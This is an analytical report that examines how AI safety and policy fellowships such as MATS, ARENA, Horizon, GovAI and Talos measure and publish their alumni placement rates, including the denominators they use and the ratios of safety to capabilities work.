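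There are probably far fewer organizations than founders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that MATS allowed "many of us" to get to know each other before starting it, which suggests that several of its founders were alumni. A young organization may also have two or three employees or a hundred, so the percentage of alumni who became founders doesn't show how much of the field MATS alumni built. The percentage is still unusually high for a training program that had no track for founders until 2026. By late 2026, neither MATS's home page nor its application page gave a percentage for founders, although the home page still mentioned that alumni have founded organizations.

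### Why did 80 percent become 75?

MATS hasn't explained the fall from 80 to 75 percent. Five percent of 446 people is about 22, so a small change could account for it. The most likely reason is that the newer figure includes two cohorts from 2025, which make up between a fifth and just under half of the group. The 80 percent figure left out everyone who finished in 2025 or later, while the 75 percent figure leaves out only those who finished in 2026.

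If older alumni stayed at 80 percent, these cohorts would need a rate of roughly 57 to 69 percent to bring the total down to 75. That is quite plausible, because three quarters of the summer 2025 fellows continued into a six-month extension, so by the middle of 2026 many had been looking for work for only a few months. The scholars who answered about five months after the 2024 extension were at 61 percent, not counting part-time safety work. But the calculation is rough, because both published figures are rounded and a difference of a couple of points would change the result a good deal.

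A second possibility is that alumni left the field. If the 2025 cohorts were also at 80 percent, a net total of about 22 older alumni, or about one in ten of those who had been doing safety work, would have had to leave it since the previous count. Some departures are inevitable, and older cohorts have had more time for them, but this seems like a lot for less than a year during a hiring boom in AI safety.

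MATS may also have counted more carefully the second time. If staff looked everyone up again, they might have found that some profiles from the first count were out of date, or decided that certain jobs at AI companies didn't qualify after all. The description of the category stayed the same between June and September, but staff may have applied it differently. All three explanations could be partly true. MATS could mostly settle the matter by publishing the new rate for people who graduated before 2025, which it must have if it counted everyone again.

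The difference between 75 and 80 percent only slightly changes what a donor pays per alumnus in safety work. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which comes to $51,000 per alumnus in safety work if 80 percent of alumni work in the field and $54,400 if 75 percent do. Neither amount includes the extension, and both assume that new fellows will do as well as earlier ones. The cost per person could change far more depending on how many of them would have ended up in safety work anyway.

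### Where the numbers probably come from

MATS doesn't explain how it got the 80 percent figure either, and the best clue is its claim about 200 people at named employers. That number can't have come from its 2025 alumni survey, which had only 123 respondents. MATS must have had another source that covered many more people, most likely the search for each alumnus's current job that its staff said they were doing in 2024. The 80 percent probably came from the same search, which would make it more complete than the 78 percent, though it would still be unclear how MATS handled alumni it couldn't find.

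MATS has said it is working on an updated impact analysis. It still quotes the 2024 survey when people ask what difference the program makes, although that survey covered about 157 of the 446 people who had finished the program by the end of 2025.

The 2025 survey can't fill the gap. The only published account of it is an unsigned analysis from May 2026, hosted away from the main website. MATS probably wrote it, because it uses application records and mentors' evaluations that outsiders wouldn't have. Its table puts 50 to 100 percent of each cohort's respondents at a "frontier lab" (86 of 106 overall), but the accompanying text says that 50 to 80 percent or more work at AI safety nonprofits or companies. The table is almost certainly wrong. It has all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension at frontier AI companies, but in December 2024 MATS knew of only one person from that extension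 who had joined one.

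## What do ARENA and the other technical programs report?

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) has published a long report on each of its last five cohorts, usually with the number of people behind each percentage. The weakness of these reports is that ARENA collects nearly all of its data by the last day of a course of about five weeks, whereas MATS surveyed some alumni up to two years after they had finished.

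ARENA judges each course by four criteria: whether it attracted strong participants, taught them machine learning skills for safety work, brought them into the AI safety community and sped up their move into a safety career. Only the fourth concerns placements, and ARENA measures it with surveys at the start of the course and on the last day. In both surveys, participants rate out of 10 how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them. On the last day, they also rate whether the course has left them better placed to do technical safety work and report their progress in finding a job.

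These are the results for the five cohorts:

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed safety job or offer | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply | Average confidence, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (Sept–Oct 2024) | 33 | 4 | Not reported | 24 | 7.7, 8.2 |
| 5.0 (Apr–May 2025) | 28 | 8 | Not reported | 19 | 7.9, 8.4 |
| 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | 27 | 4 | At least 2 | 23 | 7.7, 8.4 |
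| 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | 29 | None reported | 4 | 24 | 8.3, 8.7 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 7.4, 8.7 |

Some of the groups overlap. In ARENA 6.0, for example, one of the four people with an offer was still applying for other jobs. The summary of the ARENA 7.0 report lists 24 people as applying or planning to apply, but the detailed section lists 14 applying and 11 planning to, a total of 25. The 24 is probably right, because adding the four people in hiring processes and the one part-time researcher brings the cohort to 29.

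### Jobs that came before the course

Across the five cohorts, 22 of 143 participants (15 percent) had a confirmed full-time job or offer in AI safety when the course ended. At least half of the 22 already had it when they arrived. ARENA reported that all six people with confirmed positions in ARENA 8.0 had received their offers before the course started, as had most of the eight in ARENA 5.0. It said that those in ARENA 5.0 who already had offers had come mainly to learn skills they would need in their new jobs. Some of the eight were about to start or continue a doctorate.

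So at most 11 of the 143 could have found their job during the course, and the true number may well be lower. ARENA described the four offers in the 6.0 cohort as "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" full-time safety work, without saying when they were made. Training people who are about to start a safety job seems a good use of a bootcamp, since they will use the skills immediately, but the course didn't get them those jobs.

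ARENA has been fairly open about this, but not consistently. The summary of its 5.0 report includes the qualification about the eight offers, while the careers section omits it and presents the offers as evidence of the program's impact. The 8.0 report discloses the timing in both places, but it describes two participants as "counterfactual placements" because their hiring processes had begun as a result of being at ARENA. Neither had a confirmed job yet, so they were at most potential placements.

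The ARENA 8.0 results look quite different depending on which outcome is counted. Of the 26 participants, 25 (96 percent) either had a safety job lined up or intended to get one. Six (23 percent) had one lined up, and none had received an offer during the course. ARENA published enough detail for readers to work out all three figures, which is more than most programs do.

The number of confirmed jobs seems to depend mostly on whom ARENA admits. The two cohorts with the most confirmed positions were 5.0, which included eight people who were already alignment researchers, and 8.0, which included eight who came from safety jobs or other fellowships. ARENA 6.0 had one alignment researcher and ARENA 7.0 had three. A program could raise its last-day placement rate by admitting more people who already work in the field, though it would probably change their careers the least.

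Participants' enjoyment of the course doesn't match job outcomes either. The 7.0 cohort gave ARENA its best rating to date, 9.7 out of 10, and ARENA called the course "arguably the most successful" of its 2025 grant period. But it reported no confirmed jobs for that cohort and noted that the technical safety job market was still very competitive.

### Confidence and speed

Average confidence that AI safety is the right field rose in every cohort, by between 0.4 and 1.3 points. The rise was largest in ARENA 8.0, which had the lowest starting average, and went from 7.4 to 8.7. ARENA 7.0 also finished at 8.7, but started at 8.3. The 8.0 cohort had more PhD students and postdocs from outside the field, so they probably had more to learn about it. Each cohort had fewer than 35 people, so small differences between cohorts don't mean much.

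ARENA chooses participants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, so most start out fairly sure they will, and some can't give a higher rating at the end. Two people in the 5.0 cohort answered 10 out of 10 both times. Participants also give their second rating after several weeks among people who work on AI safety and after advice on how to get hired. Some of their enthusiasm will probably fade once they are home and sending applications.

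ARENA treats the increase as evidence that the course lets people test whether the work suits them. If so, the course should also put some people off, which ARENA says would be equally useful. In the 4.0 cohort, ARENA found that two people had become less sure. Its later reports mostly give averages, which can hide such changes. For ARENA 8.0, it reported that 18 of the 26 participants had changed their career goals at least partly, four of them significantly, but it didn't say in which direction.

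Starting ratings can also be inaccurate. Some people in ARENA 6.0 said they had rated their skills too high at first because they hadn't realized how much they didn't know, which made their improvement look too small. ARENA now asks participants on the last day how accurate their first ratings were. In ARENA 7.0, roughly equal numbers said they had been too high, too low and about right, while in ARENA 8.0 most people thought they had been about right. These answers concern technical skills, but first ratings of career confidence could be unreliable for the same reason.

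The fourth criterion is about a faster transition, but none of these questions directly measures speed. In the closest one, participants estimate how long they would have needed to learn the material on their own. The cohort averages range from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks, which suggests that the course saves about five weeks. These estimates are guesses, and they cover learning, not finding a job. They may also miss what the course does best. One ARENA 8.0 participant wrote that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, and that person might never have finished alone.

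To properly measure how quickly participants move into safety work, ARENA would need to know when each one started their first safety job, and ideally when similar people who didn't attend started theirs.

### What happened next

ARENA also asks participants about their situation when they arrive, so it can use its last-day survey to distinguish new jobs from ones they already had. Many programs with better-known placement rates can't make this distinction, or at least don't publish it.

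The survey can't show whether people who were looking for jobs got them. In ARENA 8.0, 19 of the 26 participants were in a hiring process, applying or planning to apply. MATS found that even its extension scholars, who had done far more research than someone finishing a five-week course, rarely ended up with exactly what they had planned.

ARENA's five reports don't follow up on where earlier cohorts went. The 8.0 report says that outcomes should become clearer over the following months, as job applicants hear back from employers. The 4.0 cohort finished in October 2024, so its outcomes should be fairly easy to establish. At ten minutes a person, looking up all 143 people would take about 24 hours.

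ARENA knows what some of its alumni are doing. Liza Tennant was finishing or had just finished a PhD at University College London when she took part in ARENA 5.0, and by that September she was a researcher at Google DeepMind. She has spoken to three later cohorts. ARENA also arranges for participants to talk one-to-one with alumni who work in AI safety. When it advertised its seventh course, ARENA (2025) listed alumni working as engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and others who had founded organizations or gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal. The list shows that ARENA graduates can get these positions, but without numbers it doesn't show how often they do.

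### Readers' questions about ARENA 4.0

One commenter on the 4.0 report said it was impossible to judge whether the program was cost-effective without knowing what it had cost. They also doubted that a five-week course with all expenses paid was a cheap way for people to discover that AI safety doesn't suit them, compared with a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, a nonprofit that organizes short research events.

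ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical training programs because it selected people carefully and paid for their travel and accommodation but gave no stipend. It pointed to four "immediate transitions" into safety jobs and 24 people pursuing such jobs. It also said that two of 33 people becoming less sure was a low rate of attrition, and that a hackathon gives people a first exposure while ARENA gives them four weeks of training. This is a reasonable defense of the course as training, but it weakens the case for the course as a test of fit, because a test that changes the minds of two people out of 33 is expensive.

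The reply didn't include a cost, but another reader found a public Open Philanthropy grant of £245,895 for the program. If the grant covered all costs, ARENA spent about £7,450 on each of its 33 participants, far less than the $40,800 that MATS has given as its cost per additional fellow. Dividing the grant by the four jobs gives about £61,500 each, but this is a fair estimate of the cost per placement only if all four people got their jobs because of ARENA and none of the other 29 found one later.

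The same reader asked how four people had completed full hiring processes in about a month. They also asked whether the employers shared the London Initiative for Safe AI's offices, where ARENA runs, and what would have happened without the course. The thread ends without an answer. Networking in the building could partly explain the speed, since participants in every cohort have valued meeting researchers at lunch. But given the reports on ARENA 5.0 and 8.0, the most likely explanation is that at least some of the four had offers before they arrived, in which case "transitions" was the wrong word for them.

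### LASR Labs and the research programs

LASR Labs has said in recruitment posts that 90 percent of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", the highest headline figure among these programs. An outside audit of 17 talent programs in 2026 found this claim only in recruitment material, and found that LASR Labs had not published an impact report that might explain it.

The claim gives no number of alumni, date or source. "Have gone on to work" could include people who have since left, unlike the "now working" that MATS uses. LASR Labs may still have a very good record, because each participant helps produce a paper over 13 weeks and so finishes with more to show an employer than ARENA participants do. But each cohort has only 12 to 16 people, so one person changes the rate by 6 to 8 percentage points.

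Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time, remote program of mentored research. It raised $50 million in 2026 after a review of its work that covered around 80 people and that Kairos called a "shallow retrospective." Such a review can be useful to a funder, particularly if staff looked closely at each career, but it doesn't give a placement rate for SPAR because Kairos runs other programs too.

The audit also covered Astra and Apart Research, and found that neither had published a comparison with applicants it rejected. Apart runs both a research fellowship and hackathons, so it matters which group a figure describes. Counting people who spent a weekend at a hackathon as alumni, along with fellows who spent months on a paper, would make a placement rate much lower.

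The LinkedIn search across nine fellowships included both Pivotal and Apart's fellowship, and 139 of its profiles (21.5 percent) listed at least one other fellowship. Pivotal's and Apart's figures may therefore count some of the same people as other programs' figures. ARENA's may too, because some of its graduates go on to research fellowships and some participants in ARENA 8.0 had recently finished one.

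### ML4Good's assessment

ML4Good published an assessment of its own impact in 2026, the day before its staff commented on the audit. It had already used the assessment in a funding application, and said the audit had prompted it to make the assessment public. Other programs probably have similar documents that only their funders have seen.

ML4Good's bootcamps last eight days and take about 20 people each. Applicants agree in advance to complete surveys after the course. They don't sign anything, but the agreement should still help the response rate. One organizer has said that there is otherwise little follow-up beyond occasional meetups and updates.

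In the assessment, ML4Good gives the response rate for its alumni survey and tries to estimate outcomes for those who didn't answer. The estimation method can matter as much as the survey. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, 60 answer, and 30 of those work in AI safety. If the other 40 work in safety at the same rate, the placement rate is 50 percent. If they are half as likely to, it is 40 percent, and if none of them do, it is 30 percent. The middle assumption is often the most sensible, and a program can test it by looking up a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

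ML4Good also gives a "fully loaded" cost per outcome, which includes overheads such as staff salaries as well as the direct cost of each course. This cost depends on the same assumption. If the imaginary program had spent $300,000, each safety worker would have cost $6,000, $10,000 or $7,500 respectively. The cost also depends on what counts as an outcome, which for an eight-day course probably can't be only a job. When it advertised its summer and autumn courses, ML4Good (2026) described the next step for participants as a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project. The same post listed MATS alongside the UK AI Safety Institute and the European Commission as places where alumni had taken roles, but it is unclear whether the people at MATS were fellows or staff.

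ML4Good decided which outcomes to measure before it sent the survey, so it couldn't pick the most flattering ones after reading the answers. But it hadn't decided before the courses ran, so staff may already have had some idea of how alumni were doing. It put its caveats beside the headline figure, where readers are more likely to notice them. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

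Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good roughly estimated that the best three participants in a course often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If that is right, a course with a high cost per outcome could be better value than a cheaper one that found no such participants.

AI Safety Camp, which puts people new to the field into project teams with a research mentor, has also published a cost estimate. It commissioned outside assessors, who used a survey and tracked what participants did afterward. They estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. The percentage is low partly because it excludes people who would probably have become researchers anyway, whereas LASR Labs' 90 percent includes them.

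### The published rates side by side

| Program | Figure | Denominator | Time since program | Source of data | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% working in alignment, transparency and security | Alumni who finished before 2026, number not given | About six months to over four years | Not stated | Application page, 2026 |
| ARENA 4.0 to 8.0 | 15% with a confirmed safety job or offer, at least half of them from before the course | 143 participants | None (last day) | Surveys | Five impact reports, added together here |
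| ARENA 8.0 | 23% with a confirmed safety job, all from before the course | 26 participants who finished | None (last day) | Survey | Impact report, 2026 |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to safety or security work | "Alumni", number not given | Not stated | Not stated | Recruitment posts |
| AI Safety Camp | 5–10% became researchers who otherwise wouldn't have | Participants | Varies | Survey and tracking | Commissioned outside assessment |

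## What do the governance and policy fellowships report?

Some policy fellowships place people in jobs as part of the program. Horizon, for example, can pay a fellow's salary for up to two years in a government office, whereas ARENA participants look for work after the course. A placement figure for a program like Horizon could refer to the post that comes with the fellowship or to the job that follows it, and only the later job is comparable to what MATS or ARENA would call a placement.

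### Horizon

Horizon's fellows train part-time for about ten weeks and then look for a host organization in Washington, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. The host directs their work. Most fellows in the 2027 cohort will stay for 12 months, with a possible second term, on a base salary of at least $130,000. Junior fellows stay for six months and can go only to think tanks.

In its call for that cohort, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon reports that it matches nearly 100 percent of its fellows with a host, and that over 90 percent of its alumni "have transitioned to full-time roles in policy and government after their fellowship ended". The match rate isn't very surprising, because the host gets a trained employee whose salary someone else pays. The alumni figure means much more, because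 by then an employer has to pay the salary.

Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, from a year earlier, gives a slightly different account, as does *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation by the donor adviser Founders Pledge. The evaluation refers to Antony Blinken as Secretary of State, so it was probably written before 2025.

| Document | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
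| Founders Pledge | 100% | Fellows placed with a host |
| Founders Pledge | 100% | Fellows who finished and stayed in policy and public service |
| Horizon's 2025 call | More than 90% | Alumni in policy and government roles |
| Horizon's 2025 call | 100% | The same, counting graduate programs |
| Horizon's 2026 call | Nearly 100% | Fellows matched with a host |
| Horizon's 2026 call | Over 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time policy and government roles |

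The difference between 100 and 90 percent may depend mainly on whether graduate students count. It could also reflect timing, because Horizon's first cohort finished its first year only in late 2023, so Founders Pledge can't have had many finishers to assess. Founders Pledge considered it "too early to confidently evaluate" the fellowship's effect on careers, although all the fellows it interviewed planned to stay in public service.

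None of these documents gives the number of people who have finished. Horizon mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, but that includes people still in their posts. "Over 90 percent" is a high rate whatever the number, but if 60 people had finished, it would mean that at most five were doing something else, and a few more departures would push the rate below 90 percent.

Horizon's category covers any policy or government work, which is much broader than AI safety. Its fellows also come from biotechnology and other fields. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on Russian biotechnology research. One had helped run a federal program that gave out free COVID tests and masks. This work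 fits Horizon's stated purpose of bringing technical expertise into government, but its 90 percent is not comparable with MATS's 75 percent.

Zwetsloot also said that a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or a federal agency. On LinkedIn this would look like a move to a government job, though Horizon would be paying for both years. Anyone tracing Horizon's alumni online would need each fellowship's end date to avoid counting current fellows as government staff.

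The People Lab at Harvard timed its measurements more carefully in *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a study of four US public service fellowships outside AI. It checked who held a government job in the year immediately after the fellowship, and followed careers for up to eight years from the fellowship's start. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting.

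### GovAI

Fellows in GovAI's three-month programs do a supervised research project at GovAI's offices and aren't placed in a government post, so any job they hold afterward is a new one or one they already had. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that about 60 percent of alumni held a "longer-term role in AI governance" one year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields.

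GovAI's measure is stricter than most. It covers all alumni at the same point, one year after the fellowship, while MATS's figure combines alumni at different points. GovAI also leaves out temporary jobs and puts alumni who work on AI safety outside governance in the other 40 percent. If it used MATS's category, which includes those alumni and the independent researchers, its rate would probably be well above 60 percent.

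The report doesn't give the number of alumni behind the percentage. GovAI's first cohort of 2025 began in January and ran for three months, so nobody from that year had been out for a full year when GovAI wrote the report in early 2026. The 60 percent must come from earlier and smaller cohorts. GovAI gives the 2025 total as 81 fellows, which it calls a 125 percent increase, so there were about 36 in 2024. (The director's introduction has 74 for 2025 instead of 81. The larger number fits GovAI's other growth figures better.)

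GovAI also names employers, but for different people. It lists where "many of our 2025 graduates" have already gone:

- in government, the UK AI Security Institute
- at think tanks and nonprofits, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Law and AI and the SafeAI Forum
- in industry, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies

The 60 percent can't yet include these graduates, and it doesn't measure how many alumni work at places like those listed. GovAI doesn't break down either group by type of employer, so the share in government is unknown.

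GovAI's own research posts are also hard to classify. Its Research Scholars, of whom there were 15 in 2025, hold one-year visiting positions. A fellow who became a scholar would be working full-time on AI governance, but GovAI doesn't explain whether a one-year job counts as "longer-term". It also sends some staff on secondment to the UK's technology department and the OECD, where they do government or international work while remaining GovAI staff.

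GovAI will probably be able to answer most of these questions soon, if it can't already. It has built what it calls its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and plans to use it to improve recruitment, selection and career support. The 60 percent figure most likely came from the same work.

### Talos

Talos Network is the only one of these programs to publish a figure with both a numerator and a denominator. In a donation appeal that seems to date from late 2025, it reported that 70 percent of its alumni since 2022 (58 of 83) had moved into "roles directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". It names the European Commission, the UK AI Security Institute, the OECD, national parliaments, and think tanks such as RAND Europe and the Centre for European Policy Studies, but doesn't give a number for any of them.

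The denominator of 83 looks a little low. A year earlier, Talos Network (2024) counted 66 graduates and said most were in influential AI governance positions. Talos trains about 50 people a year, so by late 2025 it should have had well over 83, and the 2025 appeal mentions an alumni network of more than 100. Talos probably left out its newest graduates, as MATS does, which is fair if it also left them out of the 58. If it dropped people it couldn't trace, the 70 percent is too high. With 100 graduates in the denominator, for example, the rate would be 58 percent.

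It is also unclear whether the 58 include people whom Talos was still paying. After an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels, Talos matches its top fellows with a paid placement of about six months. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that hosts fellows, puts the length at four to six months in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* and confirms that Talos provides the money. Fellows who started there in October would still have been on placement at the end of the year, doing AI policy work in jobs due to end within a few months.

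Talos has said that many placements turn into full-time jobs, but it gives no number. It could easily track the share of fellows whose hosts hired them afterward, because it knows every host and every end date. That figure would also be useful to donors, whom Talos asks for €20,000 per placement.

Talos describes its record as "independently validated", citing a survey by the careers organization 80,000 Hours in which AI safety organizations ranked it the second-best source of policy talent. The survey is good evidence that employers like its fellows, but it didn't measure where the 83 alumni work. Talos's own target is also lower than its reported rate. On the funding site Manifund, it says it aims for more than 400 graduates by 2030 and more than 200 people in AI policy careers, or about half. Talos may have been cautious, or it may have meant only policy careers and not safety work in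 general.

### ERA and IAPS

ERA and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that runs its own fellowship, publish fellows' names and short biographies. ERA's alumni page profiles a selection of successful former fellows, while its *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* and IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* introduce people by cohort. None of these pages includes a placement rate.

Unlike percentages, the cohort lists show what fellows were doing when they arrived. Two of ERA's 2025 technical fellows were doctoral students, at Harvard and Cambridge. If they are still there a year later, someone searching profiles would record two university placements, although both were there before the fellowship. One of IAPS's 2026 senior fellows is a US Marine Corps pilot, who would count as a government employee on the same basis. Another fellow had just finished MATS and may appear in its figures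 too. With a full list of names, an outsider could also look everyone up and calculate a rate without relying on survey responses.

### Which policy jobs count?

Many officials work on AI along with other subjects. In 2023 an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that its Horizon AI fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law mostly about semiconductors and research funding that includes some AI provisions. Senator Todd Young's office said that its Horizon biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement" in AI policy. Horizon can count both as policy staff. A program that counts only AI governance has to decide how much of a job must involve AI, and it can't tell from the job title how much does. The simplest solution is to ask alumni roughly what share of their time they spend on AI and publish the threshold.

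Other officials can't discuss their work. Someone at a defense or intelligence agency may be allowed to name the department but not the project, and a congressional aide may leave questions about the work to the senator's press office. Staff searching profiles would probably have to guess or list these people as "unknown." Many of these officials could answer a survey question that asked only whether their job involves reducing risks from AI. The program would still have to combine small agencies in its results, as with small cohorts.

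Government jobs can also disappear for political reasons. When a member of Congress loses an election, the staff lose their jobs, however good they were. Agencies also reorganize. *2025 in review* (2026), from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that supports the US civil service, describes a year of mass layoffs and the "wholesale decimation" of federal agencies. Horizon reported more than 90 percent in both the summer of 2025 and 2026, so its alumni may have avoided the worst of this. But the 2026 figure covers people who "have transitioned" into policy jobs, so, like Anthropic's, it can't fall when someone loses one. A program could show both initial placements and later changes by reporting each person's first job after the fellowship and their current one. For example, this would show that someone who lost a post in a reorganization and moved to a think tank had stayed in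 the field.

Policy staff at AI companies are probably the most contentious group. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its graduates' destinations, and its Research Scholars have gone to Microsoft. A person on a company's policy team might write its rules for testing dangerous models, argue against a bill that would make such tests compulsory, or do both. These are all AI governance in the ordinary sense, but funders may feel very differently about the two kinds of work, so it would help to report company policy staff separately.

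### What critics have asked programs to disclose

Press coverage of Horizon has mostly been about its funders, but it also gives some idea of how much outsiders can learn about a government placement. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. US law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

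Fellows' names and hosts were public. Politico took some of them from Horizon's website, which also showed that the fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Politico had more trouble finding out what fellows did and who paid for them. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on the senator's plan to license AI companies. Open Philanthropy wouldn't say how much it had spent on Horizon fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

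Zwetsloot replied that Horizon doesn't pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their views on AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. A month later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Both statements are about Horizon's independence and leave open what a program should publish about each placement.

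Two years later, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is the closest thing to a breakdown of Horizon's placements in Congress. These fifteen are a small part of the more than 85 fellows and alumni Horizon had that summer, though the count may not include everyone on committee staffs. The Examiner also cited Horizon's published profiles of two fellows who worked on export controls for AI chips, and presented their later job offers as a sign of Horizon's lasting influence. Horizon responded that host organizations direct the fellows' work.

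Horizon presents a fellow getting a government job as a success in its call for applicants, while the Examiner treats it as a cause for concern. A program that expects such coverage has some reason to publish less about individual fellows. It could still publish totals by type of office, along with who paid fellows during the fellowship and how many the host later hired, which would answer much of what critics and funders want to know.

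In Europe, the source of funding can determine whether a placement happens. Talos told donors that some government institutions can't take staff whose salary comes entirely from a single US donor, and that most of its money had come from Coefficient Giving. It asked for €200,000 from other sources to make those placements possible. The placement hosts it listed at the time were nearly all think tanks and nonprofits.

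## How many alumni go to frontier AI companies, and how should they be counted?

MATS and GovAI both name Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their alumni's employers, but neither publishes how many alumni each company has hired. The 2025 MATS survey includes a table of alumni at "frontier labs", but the table is almost certainly wrong. The few figures for alumni who do capabilities work, or who work at a frontier AI company outside its safety teams, range from 1.4 percent to about 10 percent. The lowest and highest figures both come from MATS.

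Christopher Clay's estimate lies in between. He searched LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and later told a reader that he had put the number of fellows working for frontier companies at about 30, or 4.5 percent, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team. He gave no breakdown by company.

### The 2024 survey before and after its correction

In its 2024 survey, MATS counted 56 respondents in alignment work and one in capabilities work, a ratio of 56 to 1. It had originally counted five people in capabilities work, which made the ratio about 11 to 1. Including the two people who answered late would make it about 19 to 1. Nobody changed jobs between these versions, so the ratios differ only because of how four people are counted.

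Two of the people MATS removed from its count had either joined a later cohort or left early. Both had still spent time at MATS and were doing capabilities work, so they are relevant to where participants end up.

MATS also published the job descriptions of the three people within the survey's scope, including the two who answered late. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was a founder at an incubator for defensive technology, who arguably does safety work. A reader could reasonably count one, two or all three as working on capabilities. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the person doing both alignment and pretraining may be counted on both sides of the ratio.

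The ratio also depends on who counts as working in alignment. Without the independent researchers, the survey has 35 people in alignment jobs for each one in capabilities.

### The 8-to-1 comment

In 2026, a commenter gave a much lower ratio under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the post in which Asya Bergal described Coefficient Giving's career surveys. Replying to someone who had quoted the 2024 survey, the commenter said that "longitudinal MATS career data" showed eight alumni employed in safety roles for every one in capabilities roles.

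The commenter wrote "our alumni", so they almost certainly work at MATS. They are probably Ryan Kidd, because the comment begins "I now think" and revises an estimate from a post he wrote in 2023. Kidd was co-executive director of MATS from 2022 and became its CEO in 2026, so he would know where its alumni went. But the comment gives only the ratio, not the number of people, the date of the data or a definition of a capabilities role.

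MATS doesn't appear to have published the data. Kidd's correction to the 2024 survey is in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. In the same discussion, he said MATS would share its research on alumni's jobs separately. Two years later, MATS wrote in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact was "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst's first tasks include checking automatically collected career data and consolidating older records, so the 8-to-1 ratio probably comes from data MATS hadn't finished cleaning.

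If 80 percent of alumni work in safety and eight do so for every one in capabilities, about 10 percent work in capabilities. With the newer figure of 75 percent, the capabilities share is about 9 percent. It would be lower if "employed" leaves out independent researchers and PhD students. If only half of alumni have a safety job in this narrower sense, about 6 percent work in capabilities. These estimates imply that roughly 27 to 45 of the 446 people who had finished MATS by the end of 2025 work in capabilities.

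| Figure | Group | Capabilities share | Safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, first version | 72 respondents | 7% | 11 to 1 |
| 2024 survey, corrected | 72 respondents | 1.4% | 56 to 1 |
| 2024 survey, with two late answers | 74 respondents | 4.1% | 19 to 1 |
| Clay's estimate | About 650 profiles from nine fellowships | 4.5%, frontier companies only | About 17 to 1, if 78% work in safety |
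| 2026 comment | MATS alumni, number not given | About 6–10%, calculated from the ratio | 8 to 1 |

### Why the ratios differ

Alumni described their own work in the survey, whereas MATS staff or software presumably sorted the jobs in the career data. A few disagreements over how to classify jobs would be enough to explain the gap. If five of the 56 people who chose an alignment category had jobs that MATS would call capabilities work, the survey's ratio would be 51 to 6, or 8.5 to 1. Such disagreements could easily arise at AI companies, where someone who makes a model follow instructions more reliably might call that alignment, while an outsider might call it product development.

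The roughly 85 people who didn't answer could also explain it. If 34 of them (40 percent) were working in safety, the total in safety would be 90. A ratio of 8 to 1 would then require about 11 people in capabilities, so about ten of the 85 would have to be working there. That seems quite likely, since someone who has moved to a pretraining team has less reason to fill in a survey from an alignment program.

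Alumni have also changed jobs since 2024, when 21 respondents were independent researchers. Some of their grants will have run out, and people with machine learning experience can usually find work at an AI company, though not always on a safety team. Other alumni may have changed teams within the same company, which a profile search could miss. "Longitudinal" could also mean that MATS counted every job an alumnus had held, in which case one person could count on both sides.

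Nearly two thirds of the 446 alumni (289) finished after the four cohorts in the survey and entered a different job market. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. But frontier AI companies were also hiring quickly for capabilities work, so it isn't clear which way the newer cohorts would move the ratio.

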